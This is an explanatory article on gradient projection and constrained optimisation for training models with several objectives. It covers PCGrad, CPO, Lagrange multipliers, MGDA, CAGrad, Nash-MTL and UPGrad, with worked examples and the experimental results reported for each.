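# Gradient projection and constrained policy optimisation for learning with several objectives

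## What does it mean for training objectives to conflict, and how does a limit differ from an objective?

Gradient projection and constrained policy optimisation are methods for training a single model when several measures of its behaviour matter at once. A company may want a chatbot that gives helpful answers and very few harmful ones. A robotics group may want one controller that can both open drawers and push blocks. Training that improves one of these measures often worsens another. Two families of methods, both based on simple vector arithmetic, deal with this problem. One edits the training signal so that progress on one goal does less damage to the rest. Its best-known method is PCGrad, introduced in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). The other treats some quantities as limits that every update must satisfy. Its starting point is constrained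 policy optimisation (CPO), introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017).

### Gradients, steps and conflict

A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called its parameters and written θ. A loss L(θ) measures how badly the model does at some task, so lower is better. The gradient of the loss, g, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction, from θ to θ − t·g, where t is a small step size.

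An objective is a quantity that training is meant to improve. Two objectives, A and B, each have a loss and a gradient, and a step that lowers one loss may raise the other. The inner product can be used to predict when this will happen. For arrows u = (u1, u2) and v = (v1, v2), it is u·v = u1v1 + u2v2, which is positive if the arrows point broadly the same way, zero if they are at right angles and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. When the parameters move by −t·d, where t is positive and d is any direction, B's loss changes by about −t(gB·d), where gB is B's gradient. So B's loss falls if gB·d is positive and rises if it is negative. This estimate is only good for small steps, because a long step on a sharply curved loss can change the loss by a very different amount.

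Suppose a model has two parameters, and at their current values the gradients of the losses for objectives A and B are gA = (4, 0) and gB = (−1, 1). Their inner product is −4. Dividing this by the gradients' lengths, 4 and √2, gives the cosine of the angle between them, about −0.71. Yu and colleagues call two gradients conflicting when this cosine is negative, as it is here. A gradient descent step on A alone, with a learning rate of 0.01, lowers A's loss by about 0.16 and raises B's by about 0.04.

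Adding the gradients and stepping against their sum, (3, 1), still raises B's loss. The sum has an inner product of 12 with gA and −2 with gB, so the same small step lowers A's loss by 0.12 and raises B's by 0.02. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) points out that such cases are easy to construct for averaged gradients. Here B's loss rises as much because of the gradients' sizes as their directions, since gA is almost three times as long as gB. If the two had been equally long, at the same angle, a small step against the sum would have lowered both losses.

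The step lowered the total loss by 0.10, as it was meant to, so none of this makes summing the losses a mistake. Yu and colleagues say that conflicting gradients do no harm on their own and become a problem only under further conditions.

Projection is the basic tool for removing a conflict. To project u off v, subtract the part of u that lies along v:

u − (u·v / |v|²) v

where |v|² is the squared length of v. For gA and gB the fraction is −4/2 = −2, so the result is gA + 2gB = (2, 2). Its inner product with gB is zero, which means that a small step against it leaves B's loss roughly where it was. A's loss still falls, at half the rate it would under gA alone (8 per unit of step size, down from 16). And (2, 2) is the closest vector to gA that does not conflict with gB, which is the sense in which projection changes as little as it can.

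### Weighted sums and Pareto points

The standard way to train on several objectives is the weighted sum, also known as linear scalarisation. The developer picks fixed weights and trains on the weighted sum of the losses as if it were a single loss. With weight w on A and 1 − w on B, the combined gradient in the running example is (5w − 1, 1 − w). A small step against it lowers both losses whenever w lies between 1/5 and 1/3. The step above went wrong only because equal weights fall outside that range. A better weight would have fixed this step, but the gradients will be different at the next one, so the range will be too.

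The field borrows terms from economics to describe good outcomes. One setting of the parameters dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A setting is Pareto optimal if no other setting dominates it, so no objective can improve without another getting worse. There are usually many Pareto optimal settings, and their losses form a trade-off curve called the Pareto front. The choice among them depends on what the developer cares about.

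Nobody can check a neural network against every other possible setting, so most theorems concern a weaker, local condition called Pareto stationarity. A point is Pareto stationary if some set of non-negative weights, adding up to 1, makes the weighted sum of the gradients zero. At such a point, no direction lowers every loss at once (*Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update*, 2026). With two non-zero gradients, this happens only when they point in exactly opposite directions. Conflict is common and often still leaves room to lower both losses. The running pair, for example, conflicts but is not Pareto stationary, because both losses still go down with w = 1/4.

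Every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) add in their survey, *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, that the reverse holds when all the losses are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and all the weights are positive. Neural network losses are not convex, so a proof that a method "converges to a Pareto stationary point" is a weaker guarantee than it seems, since there may be a much better setting that small steps can't reach.

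Convexity also affects which Pareto optimal points a weighted sum can find. Boyd and Vandenberghe write in *Convex Optimization* that minimising a weighted sum with positive weights always gives a Pareto optimal point, and that for convex problems, varying the weights finds almost every such point. If the problem is not convex, varying the weights can leave gaps. Chen and colleagues write that on a concave front, a weighted sum finds only the two ends.

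### Why a limit is different from a heavy weight

A constraint, or limit, requires a quantity to stay below a stated threshold, however much that reduces the reward. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) had people rank pairs of chatbot answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. If the question is how to become a serial killer, a full answer ranks as more helpful and a refusal ranks as less harmful. A model that refused everything would be safe but useless, so *Safe RLHF* made helpfulness the objective and set a limit on harm.

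Suppose the cap on harmful answers is 1% and training could produce any of three models. The numbers are invented. The last three columns give the helpfulness score minus a weight times the percentage of harmful answers.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmful answers | Weight 2 | Weight 10 | Weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70 | 0.5% | 69 | 65 | 45 |
| Middle | 80 | 0.9% | 78.2 | 71 | 35 |
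| Bold | 90 | 3% | 84 | 60 | −60 |

The cap rules out the bold model, leaving the middle one as the more helpful of the remaining two. A weighted sum picks the bold model at weight 2, the middle one at weight 10 and the cautious one at weight 50. Any weight from about 5 to 25 correctly selects the middle model, but the developer can't know that range beforehand, and the range can change. If a new technique raised the bold model's helpfulness to 120, a weight of 10 would select it despite its harmful answers, while the 1% cap would still exclude it.

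Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, use this difference to argue that non-negotiable requirements should be set as limits rather than weighted terms. A weight sets how much harm to accept in exchange for gains elsewhere, but it doesn't fix the final level of harm. Lowering the weight relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a cap from 1% to 2% is a change anyone can see and dispute. They accept that a weighted sum may be the better choice for a soft preference or one goal among several. They also concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a model may meet a limit on its training data but break it on new data.

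Sometimes no weight gives the best permitted answer. Their example has a single parameter x between 0 and π/2, a loss cos(x) and a limit sin(x) ≤ ε, with ε between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.5 the best permitted answer is x = π/6, which is exactly on the limit. Minimising cos(x) + c·sin(x) never gives that answer, because the front is again concave. For c below 1 it gives x = π/2, where sin(x) is twice the limit. For c above 1 it gives x = 0, where sin(x) is 0, well within the limit, but the loss is as high as it can be.

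### The multiplier as a price

The usual way to handle a limit with gradients is to charge for breaking it. The charge per unit is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. For a loss f and a limit g ≤ ε, training works on f + λ(g − ε), and λ itself moves:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(g − ε))

with η a small step size. While the model breaks the limit, λ rises and the next updates put more effort into reducing g. Once there is slack, λ falls and the updates go back to the objective. Training that alternates between the model and the multiplier in this way is a primal-dual, or Lagrangian, method. A weighted sum is the special case in which λ never moves.

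The price of a limit is its multiplier. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that when the best achievable loss varies smoothly with the limit, the multiplier equals the rate at which that loss falls as the limit loosens. For the loss (x − 3)² with the limit x ≤ 1, the best permitted point is x = 1, where the loss is 4 and the multiplier is also 4. Loosening the limit to 1.1 lowers the best loss to 3.61, a fall of about 4 times 0.1. If the best point lies strictly inside a limit, the price of that limit is zero. *Lagrange dual problem*, a set of course notes on their book, describes a firm that may exceed a limit by paying for each unit of excess and can sell any unused allowance at the same rate.

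Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed penalty weights with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that is updated during training, on a small classification task where the average predicted probability of one class had to reach 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none landed on the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 runs did. At the target, the Lagrangian model was 84% accurate, against 74% for the nearest fixed-weight model above it. They note that a finer search might well have found a fixed weight that worked, so the comparison mostly shows how much searching each method needs. On the cosine problem, however, the plain Lagrangian method does not converge, and it found the right answer only after they damped the multiplier's swings.

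### Policies, and limits on what they do over time

CPO comes from reinforcement learning, where a model learns by acting and collecting rewards. A policy π is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the prompt and the action is the answer. The advantage of an action is its expected total reward minus the average for the policy's actions in the same situation. If two actions lead to total rewards of 10 and 4, and the policy picks each half the time, the average is 7 and the advantages are +3 and −3. Training makes actions with positive advantage more likely.

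Those advantages are estimated from data the current policy collected, and they become less reliable as the new policy moves away from the current one. Neural network policies can collapse after one bad update. Many algorithms therefore confine each update to a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the estimates to hold. Achiam and colleagues measure closeness by the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and keep it below a small number δ.

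Adding limits to this setting gives a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Alongside the reward there are costs C_1 to C_m, each with a limit d_1 to d_m. If J(π) is the expected total reward and J_i(π) the expected total of cost C_i, both counting later steps for somewhat less, the problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_i(π) ≤ d_i for every i.

A policy that meets every limit is feasible, and a problem with no such policy is infeasible. Achiam and colleagues take the framework from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the book as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. Linear programming finds the best policy exactly for small problems whose workings are fully known, but it does not scale to a neural network controlling a robot.

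The limits in a CMDP apply to averages, so a chatbot can satisfy a cap on average harm and still occasionally give a harmful answer. Dai and colleagues first wrote their cap to cover every answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they replaced it with a cap on the average harm score, plus an adjustable margin.

### Where the two lines came from

Rosen introduced projection to optimisation in *The Gradient Projection Method for Nonlinear Programming. Part I. Linear Constraints* (1960). A full proof that the method converges first appeared in *Global convergence of Rosen's gradient projection method* (1989). Methods for finding steps that improve every objective together developed separately. Fliege and Svaiter extended gradient descent to several losses, without weighting them, in *Steepest descent methods for multicriteria optimization* (2000). Désidéri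 gave another way to construct a common descent direction in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (2012), and proved that following it leads to a Pareto stationary point. His construction first circulated in a 2009 report.

Uchibe and Doya brought Rosen's projection into reinforcement learning in 2007. Their rule removes any part of the reward gradient that would move the policy across an active limit (one it has already reached or broken) and adds a correction to bring the policy back. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards* (2009), they tested the rule on a toy problem with three states, one main reward and three limits. Over 20 runs, training on the plain sum of all the rewards earned the most main reward but broke one of the limits, while the projection rule found the best policy that kept all three. Achiam and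 colleagues later pointed out that the rule cannot stop a policy from becoming unsafe in the first place.

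## How does PCGrad edit conflicting gradients?

PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", applies projection between objectives. Uchibe and Doya's rule projects the reward gradient to keep it from violating limits. PCGrad has no limits to enforce, so it projects each objective's gradient to remove conflicts with any of the others. Yu and colleagues designed it for multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once and each task's loss is an objective.

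### The procedure

Each training step goes as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of each task's loss on the current batch of training data.
2. Make a copy of each gradient to edit, and keep the originals.
3. Take one task's copy and go through the other tasks in random order. If the copy has a negative inner product with another task's original gradient, project the copy off that gradient. Otherwise leave it alone.
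4. Repeat step 3 for every task, add up the copies, and move the parameters a short distance against the total.

Step 3 always compares a task's copy with an original gradient, as the listing in *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning* (Bohn, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) shows. So it doesn't matter which task's copy the algorithm edits first. With three or more tasks, though, the result can depend on the order in which the algorithm compares a copy with the other gradients.

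For the running pair, gA = (4, 0) and gB = (−1, 1), the inner product is −4, so both copies change. Projecting gA off gB gives (2, 2), as before. Projecting gB off gA gives gB + gA/4 = (0, 1). The total is (2, 3), which has an inner product of 8 with gA and 1 with gB, so a step of size 0.01 lowers A's loss by about 0.08 and B's by about 0.01. The plain sum lowered A's loss by 0.12 and raised B's by 0.02. PCGrad reduces the combined loss slightly less (0.09 against 0.10), but it raises neither loss.

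The result is still a weighted sum of the two gradients. Yu and colleagues show that for two conflicting gradients at an angle φ, the total is

(1 − cos φ · |gB|/|gA|) gA + (1 − cos φ · |gA|/|gB|) gB

Here the weights are 1.25 and 3. Scaled to add up to 1, they put about 0.29 on A, which is within the range of 1/5 to 1/3 where a small step helps both objectives. PCGrad finds such a weight without a search and computes a new one at the next step. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that PCGrad amounts to rescaling the losses at every step, possibly at random.

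When there are two tasks and their gradients are equally long, both weights equal 1 − cos φ. PCGrad then moves in the same direction as the plain sum, but further. In the running example, where the angle is 135 degrees, it moves 1.7 times as far.

However, PCGrad doesn't equalise the objectives' influence. Each loss falls at a rate of |g|² sin²φ per unit of step size, where g is that objective's gradient and φ is the angle between the two gradients. A's gradient is 2.8 times as long as B's, so A's loss falls 8 times as fast. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026) proves this quadratic dependence on gradient length and shows that it becomes linear if the edited gradients are rescaled to length 1 before they are added.

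PCGrad edits only the gradients of parameters that the tasks share, adds no settings to tune, and passes the summed gradient to an ordinary optimiser such as Adam. The optimiser can undo some of the editing. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its usual size, which leaves only the signs on the first step. Both (3, 1) and (2, 3) then become (1, 1), and B's loss stays roughly the same in either case.

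### When conflict does harm

Yu and colleagues argue that conflict does serious harm when it coincides with two other conditions, and they call the combination the "tragic triad":

- The gradients conflict.
- The gradients differ greatly in size. The measure is Φ = 2|gA||gB| / (|gA|² + |gB|²), which is 1 for equal lengths and close to 0 when one gradient dwarfs the other. For the running pair it is 0.63.
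- The total loss has high curvature, meaning that it bends sharply upwards along the direction of the step.

Curvature matters because a gradient gives only the slope at the starting point. Suppose a step moves the running model by 0.1 against gA. Based on the slopes alone, A's loss should fall by 0.4 and B's should rise by 0.1, lowering the total by 0.3. But if both losses have a curvature of 50 in that direction, each ends up 0.25 higher than the estimate (half the curvature times the squared distance). A's loss then falls by only 0.15 and B's rises by 0.35, so the total rises by 0.2. A much shorter step would avoid this but make training slow.

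Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-parameter model in which each task's loss forms a deep, curved valley. The total loss is lowest where the valleys meet, but Adam, applied to the plain sum of the losses, stalled on the floor of one valley. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran a modified version from five starting points in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, which introduced a rival rule called CAGrad. Minimising the plain sum got stuck in two runs, while PCGrad reached the Pareto set (the Pareto optimal points) in all five.

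The evidence from a real network is more limited. Yu and colleagues tracked the first 100 iterations of training a simulated robot arm on two tasks, reaching for a target and pressing a button. The estimated curvature was positive throughout and kept growing. Until the PCGrad run began to solve its second task, most iterations with conflicting gradients had conflict that was strong relative to the gradients' similarity in size (cos φ ≤ −Φ). A smaller share did afterwards. They conclude that the triad holds back early learning. But this is a correlation from one pair of tasks, and the conditions may have eased because the network had started to learn.

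### What the theorems guarantee

The two main theorems cover only the case of two tasks. Let L be an upper limit on the curvature of the total loss (formally, the Lipschitz constant of its gradient).

Theorem 1 assumes that both losses are convex and that the step size is at most 1/L. PCGrad then converges either to the lowest total loss or to a point where cos φ = −1. The proof shows that each step with conflict lowers the total loss by at least

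½ t (1 − cos²φ) |gA + gB|²

where t is the step size. This is positive unless the sum of the gradients is zero or they point in exactly opposite directions. In that last case, each projection removes the whole gradient and the model stops moving.

PCGrad can stop where the total loss is far above its minimum. With a single parameter θ and losses of θ² for objective A and 9(θ − 1)² for objective B, the two gradients are exactly opposed anywhere between 0 and 1. PCGrad therefore never leaves a starting point of 0.2, where the total loss is 5.8. Plain gradient descent on the total loss reaches θ = 0.9, where the total is 0.9. Both points are Pareto optimal, and Liu and colleagues object that PCGrad may end at any Pareto point, with no control over which.

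Yu and colleagues reply that exact opposition is unlikely in practice, because gradients computed from random batches of data are noisy. Near-opposition could still slow training. At an angle of 170 degrees, each loss falls at only 3% of the rate it would under its own gradient. They report no such slowdown in their experiments. For non-convex losses, they prove that PCGrad with a short step either reaches a point where the gradients are exactly opposed or comes close to a stationary point, where the gradient of the total loss is zero.

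Theorem 2 concerns a single step and doesn't need convex losses. It gives conditions under which a PCGrad step leaves the total loss no higher than a plain step of the same size would. Let ℓ be a lower limit on the curvature along the plain step, so that ℓ is at most L. The conditions are:

- cos φ ≤ −Φ
- ℓ ≥ ξL, where ξ = (1 − cos²φ) |gA − gB|² / |gA + gB|²
- t ≥ 2/(ℓ − ξL)

In other words, the conflict must be strong relative to the gradients' similarity in size, the curvature must be high, and the step must be long. The gradients in the running example meet the conflict condition, since their cosine of −0.71 is below the threshold of −0.63. But their ξ is 1.3, so ℓ would have to be at least 1.3L. Since ℓ can't be larger than L, the theorem does not apply. Lengthening gA to (10, 0) lowers ξ to 0.74, so the curvature condition can be met, but the step must then be at least 7.8/L.

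The proof that PCGrad beats plain gradient descent requires a step size of at least 2/L, because ℓ is at most L and ξ is never negative. Theorem 1, which proves that PCGrad converges, allows step sizes of at most 1/L, so the two proofs never cover the same step size.

Theorem 2 requires a learning rate so high that plain gradient descent cannot lower the total loss. When the curvature is at least ℓ, this is true of any learning rate of 2/ℓ or more. The theorem therefore shows that PCGrad does no worse than plain descent at these rates, but not that PCGrad lowers the loss.

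An appendix to the paper adds a case in which PCGrad improves on the plain sum when steps are short and the conflict between the gradients is mild relative to how similar they are in length. Two gradients of equal length always fall under this case. For such pairs, PCGrad and the plain sum point in the same direction, so the whole gain comes from PCGrad's longer step, and a higher learning rate would achieve the same.

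### The original experiments

The largest gains were in robotics. Meta-World is a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg. Its MT10 benchmark has 10 tasks and MT50 has 50. When Yu and colleagues added PCGrad to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, a single policy learned all 10 tasks in MT10 and about 70% of those in MT50. Without PCGrad, a single SAC policy learned fewer than half of the tasks on either benchmark, with or without a separate output layer for each task.

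Training a separate SAC agent for each task eventually matched PCGrad's success rates, but it needed about 2 million more samples on MT10 and 15 million more on MT50.

PCGrad changes both the direction and the length of the update, so Yu and colleagues also tested each change alone. Changing only the direction did worse than full PCGrad. Changing only the length did much worse, performing about as well as GradNorm, an earlier method that only rescales gradients. PCGrad also had a much better success rate on MT10 than a method that pushes the gradients of different tasks towards right angles and so removes agreement as well as conflict.

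The gains on image tasks were smaller. Yu and colleagues split CIFAR-100, a set of labelled photographs, into 20 tasks, one for each broad category. A single network with PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, against 67.7% for separate networks. Routing networks, which learn which modules to use for each task, reached 74.7% without PCGrad and 77.5% with it. On CelebA, where a network predicts 40 attributes of celebrity faces, PCGrad's average error was 8.69%, against 8.95% for an adaptation of MGDA. That comparison did not include training on a plain sum of the losses.

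On two further datasets, NYUv2 (indoor scenes) and CityScapes (street scenes), a network labels the parts of a scene and estimates depth. On NYUv2, it also estimates the angles of surfaces. The table compares MTAN, a shared network with an attention module for each task, with and without PCGrad under the same loss weighting.

| Dataset and measure | MTAN | MTAN with PCGrad |
|---|---|---|
| NYUv2, overlap with correct labels (higher is better) | 17.67 | 20.17 |
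| NYUv2, absolute depth error (lower is better) | 0.5927 | 0.5904 |
| NYUv2, surface angles within 11.25° (higher is better) | 22.99 | 22.28 |
| CityScapes, overlap with correct labels (higher is better) | 53.04 | 53.59 |
| CityScapes, absolute depth error (lower is better) | 0.0144 | 0.0171 |

On NYUv2, PCGrad with MTAN had the best result on eight of the nine measures, though Yu and colleagues took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning those methods. On CityScapes, it improved three of MTAN's four scores but increased the absolute depth error by about 19%, so avoiding conflict at each small step evidently does not ensure that every task improves.

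The NYUv2 training curves also fit poorly with the tragic triad, which is meant to explain slow optimisation. Training losses fell at about the same rate with and without PCGrad, but PCGrad reached a lower loss on new data for two of the three tasks. Yu and colleagues suggest that in supervised learning, PCGrad acts mainly as a regulariser, reducing overfitting. Kurin and colleagues later found that simply summing the task losses, with standard regularisation, does about as well.

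PCGrad also takes more time and memory, because it computes a separate gradient for every task, whereas training on the summed loss needs only one. On the same type of graphics card, PCGrad took a day instead of 12 hours on MT10 and five days instead of three on MT50, and it used twice the memory on both.

### What goes wrong with three tasks

If three tasks have gradients of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart, such as g1 = (1, 0), g2 = (−0.5, 0.866) and g3 = (−0.5, −0.866), the gradients add up to zero. The point is therefore Pareto stationary, and no small step helps all three tasks.

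PCGrad's copy of g1 conflicts with g2, and projecting it off g2 gives (0.75, 0.433). This conflicts with g3, and projecting it off g3 gives (3/8, −0.217). The second projection removes the conflict with g3 but brings back the conflict with g2 (the inner product is −3/8), and the algorithm does not check again. If PCGrad projects the copy off g3 before g2, it ends at (3/8, 0.217) and conflicts with g3 instead. *Conflict-Aware Harmonized Rotational Gradient for Multiscale Kinetic Regimes* (2026) describes the same mechanism and notes that a random order may reduce the problem but cannot remove it.

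The copies of g2 and g3 also have two possible outcomes each, so there are eight equally likely combinations. In two of them the edited gradients cancel to zero. Each of the other six gives an update of length 0.433 that lowers one task's loss, raises another's at the same rate and leaves the third roughly unchanged. For example, the update (0, 0.433) helps task 2 and harms task 3. If the losses are convex, the model already has the lowest possible total loss, but PCGrad would move it away from that point three times out of four, whereas plain descent would leave it there.

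No step from that point could have lowered all three losses, but PCGrad can also fail where such a step exists. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* gives an example with the gradients (1, √3, 0.1), (−2, 0, 0.1) and (1, −√3, 0.1). These are again about 120 degrees apart, but now they share a small positive third component. Their sum is (0, 0, 0.3), and a small step against it lowers all three losses. PCGrad, taking the tasks in numerical order, gives a total of about (0, −0.85, 0.67). The inner product of this total with the first gradient is about −1.4, so a small PCGrad step raises the first task's loss, which plain gradient descent would have lowered.

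Random ordering helps in this example because the sideways movements cancel on average. On MT50, Yu and colleagues found that a random order did significantly better than a fixed one. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates that the task that suffers depends on the order. A fixed order may therefore keep harming the same tasks. But *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Quinton and Rey, 2024) gives three gradients for which PCGrad's update always conflicts with one of them, even when averaged over the random orders.

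Yu and colleagues extend Theorem 1 to more than two tasks, but only by assuming that PCGrad's total stays within 60 degrees of the plain sum, which the algorithm does not ensure. If the shared component in the last example shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the two directions are more than 85 degrees apart. The proof also assumes that PCGrad's total is no longer than the plain sum. This is false even for the running pair, where PCGrad's total has length 3.6 and the plain sum has length 3.2. The case for PCGrad on 10, 40 or 50 tasks therefore depends on the experiments.

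*A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* also proposes a fix called PCGrad+, which repeats the projections until each edited gradient no longer conflicts with any of the original gradients. PCGrad+ provably converges to a Pareto stationary point for any number of tasks, but its update still depends on the order of the projections.

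## Which other rules combine conflicting gradients, and what does each optimise?

PCGrad removes conflicts one pair of gradients at a time and does not check the final sum of the adjusted gradients. Most alternatives define a good combined update as the solution to a small optimisation problem, which they solve at every training step.

Below, d is the update and t is the step size, so the parameters move by −t·d. An objective's gain is the inner product of its gradient with d, and for small t its loss falls by about t times its gain. In the running example, where gA = (4, 0) and gB = (−1, 1), PCGrad's update of (2, 3) has a gain of 8 for A and 1 for B.

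### MGDA: the best result for the worst-off objective

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) makes the smallest gain as large as possible. A longer update would always increase the gains, so the problem includes a charge for length. MGDA picks the d that maximises

minᵢ (gᵢ·d) − ½|d|²

This problem appears in Fliege and Svaiter's 2000 paper, and *Auto-conditioned Gradient Descent Methods for Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) writes it with the signs reversed. For a neural network, d has millions of entries, but a much smaller problem has the same answer. It is to choose one non-negative weight per objective, with the weights adding up to 1, so that the weighted average of the gradients is as short as possible. The averages that all such weights can produce form the convex hull of the gradients. For two gradients, the hull is the line segment between their tips, and MGDA's update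 is the point on it closest to the origin.

With weight w on A, the average is (5w − 1, 1 − w) and its squared length is 26w² − 12w + 2. This is smallest at w = 3/13, which gives the update d = (0.15, 0.77) and a gain of 0.62 for both objectives. If one objective's gain were below |d|², shifting some weight to it would shorten the average further. So every objective gains at least |d|², and the gain is exactly |d|² for those with positive weight, as both have here.

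MGDA's update is less than a quarter as long as PCGrad's here, and it gets shorter as the conflict gets worse. A higher learning rate can partly make up for this. The more serious drawback is that short gradients dominate the average. If gB were (1, 1), which doesn't conflict with gA, the shortest average would be gB itself, so A would get no weight. If any objective's gradient is zero, the shortest average is also zero, so MGDA stops even if every other objective could still improve, as *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) proves.

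Both effects appear in experiments. Quinton and Rey trained image classifiers with each training image as a separate objective, so images the network had already learned had gradients close to zero. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, MGDA reached 32.9% accuracy, against 47.7% for the plain average of the gradients. In *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022) ran MGDA on the indoor scenes of NYUv2. It did better than the plain sum at estimating surface angles (29.2% within 11.25°, against 22.1%) but much worse at labelling the parts of the scene (an overlap of 30.5, against 39.3). They link this to MGDA's bias towards the task with the smallest gradient.

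*A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* proposes capped MGDA, which limits the weight that any one gradient can receive. The paper tests it on a classifier trained jointly by ten clients, with an attacker who submits a reversed copy of one client's gradient. MGDA gave the two opposed gradients almost half the weight each and barely changed the model, while the capped version kept learning. Without the attacker, the two methods did about equally well. But a cap can bring conflict back. In the running example, capping each weight at 0.6 gives (1, 0.6), which raises B's loss.

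### CAGrad: staying close to the average gradient

CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent), from Liu and colleagues, also maximises the smallest gain, but only among updates close to the average gradient g₀:

maximise minᵢ (gᵢ·d) subject to |d − g₀| ≤ c|g₀|

The developer chooses c, which sets the radius of the permitted ball. At c = 0 the ball contains only g₀, so CAGrad reduces to plain gradient descent. As c grows, CAGrad's direction approaches MGDA's.

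The average of the running pair is (1.5, 0.5), where A's gain is 6 and B's is −1. Since B is worse off, CAGrad moves from the centre of the ball as far as it can in the direction of gB. With c = 0.5 it ends at (0.94, 1.06), where A's gain is 3.8 and B's is only 0.12. CAGrad reduces conflict but does not guarantee to remove it, because B's gain is −1 + 2.24c and any c below about 0.45 would still raise B's loss.

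In return, CAGrad has a definite destination. For c below 1 and a short enough step size α, Liu and colleagues prove that the squared lengths of the average loss's gradient, added up over all steps, come to at most

2(L₀(start) − L₀*) / (α(1 − c²))

where L₀ is the average loss and L₀* is the lowest value it can approach. An endless sum can only stay below a fixed number if its terms shrink to zero, so training approaches a stationary point of the average loss, just as plain descent does. The bound is 1.3 times as large at c = 0.5 as at c = 0, and 5.3 times as large at c = 0.9.

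On the one-parameter losses from the previous section, θ² for A and 9(θ − 1)² for B, MGDA stays at the starting point of 0.2, as PCGrad does. CAGrad with c = 0.5 instead reaches θ = 0.9, the same point as plain descent, at half the speed, and A's loss rises the whole way.

### Nash-MTL: a bargain that ignores units

Navon and colleagues borrow a problem from game theory, in which several players must agree on an outcome or accept a default. In Nash-MTL the players are the objectives, each player's payoff is its gain, and the default is to leave the parameters where they are. John Nash showed that only one outcome satisfies four axioms:

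- No other outcome is better for one player and at least as good for the rest.
- The order of the players makes no difference.
- Removing options that the players didn't choose doesn't change the outcome.
- Rescaling a player's payoff doesn't change the outcome.

The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the objectives' gains, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms, over all updates up to a fixed length. The resulting update is a weighted sum of the gradients in which each weight αᵢ is 1 divided by that objective's gain. If G is the matrix with the gradients as columns, the weights satisfy GᵀGα = 1/α, where the division is elementwise.

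For the running example's two gradients, Nash-MTL gives weights of 0.46 and 1.31, an update of (0.54, 1.31), and gains of 2.2 for A and 0.77 for B. The update bisects the 135-degree angle between the gradients. Navon and colleagues note that with two tasks, Nash-MTL always amounts to scaling both gradients to the same length and adding them.

Rescaling matters because the units of a loss are often arbitrary. Suppose a developer expresses A's loss in units a tenth the size, which multiplies the loss and its gradient by ten. The table shows the ratio of the fall in A's loss to the fall in B's before and after this change, with both falls measured in the original units.

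| Rule | Original units | A's loss multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| MGDA | 1 | 0.1 |
| Nash-MTL | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| PCGrad | 8 | 80 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | 32 | B's loss rises |

Navon and colleagues tested Nash-MTL on QM9, a dataset for predicting molecular properties, using 11 properties whose losses differ widely in scale. On average, Nash-MTL did 62% worse than separate networks trained for each property, CAGrad 113% worse and PCGrad 126% worse. Minimising the sum of the logarithms of the losses did 78% worse. That baseline is also unaffected by rescaling the losses but does not address gradient conflict, so much of Nash-MTL's advantage over PCGrad and CAGrad here probably comes from handling scale.

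The condition on the weights also fixes the update's length at the square root of the number of objectives, however close training is to a Pareto stationary point. The convergence proof therefore uses a step size that shrinks as the weights grow. With an ordinary step size, the fixed length can be a problem, and *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* left the unscaled version out of a comparison because it was unstable.

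### UPGrad: projecting onto the steps that harm nobody

Quinton and Rey require that no objective's gain ever be negative, a condition that PCGrad and CAGrad both fail. The updates that meet it form the dual cone of the gradients. For the running pair, an update (x, y) must satisfy 4x ≥ 0 and y − x ≥ 0, which leaves a 45-degree wedge. UPGrad projects each gradient onto the cone by finding the nearest vector inside it, then averages the results.

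Here gA becomes (2, 2) and gB becomes (0, 1), so the update is (1, 1.5), half of PCGrad's. With two objectives, the two rules' updates always point the same way. With three or more, PCGrad can bring back a conflict it has removed, whereas UPGrad imposes all the conditions at once. For the three gradients 120 degrees apart, the only vector in the cone is zero, so UPGrad makes no update. If each gradient also has a third component of 0.1, the update is about (0, 0, 0.3), which lowers all three losses.

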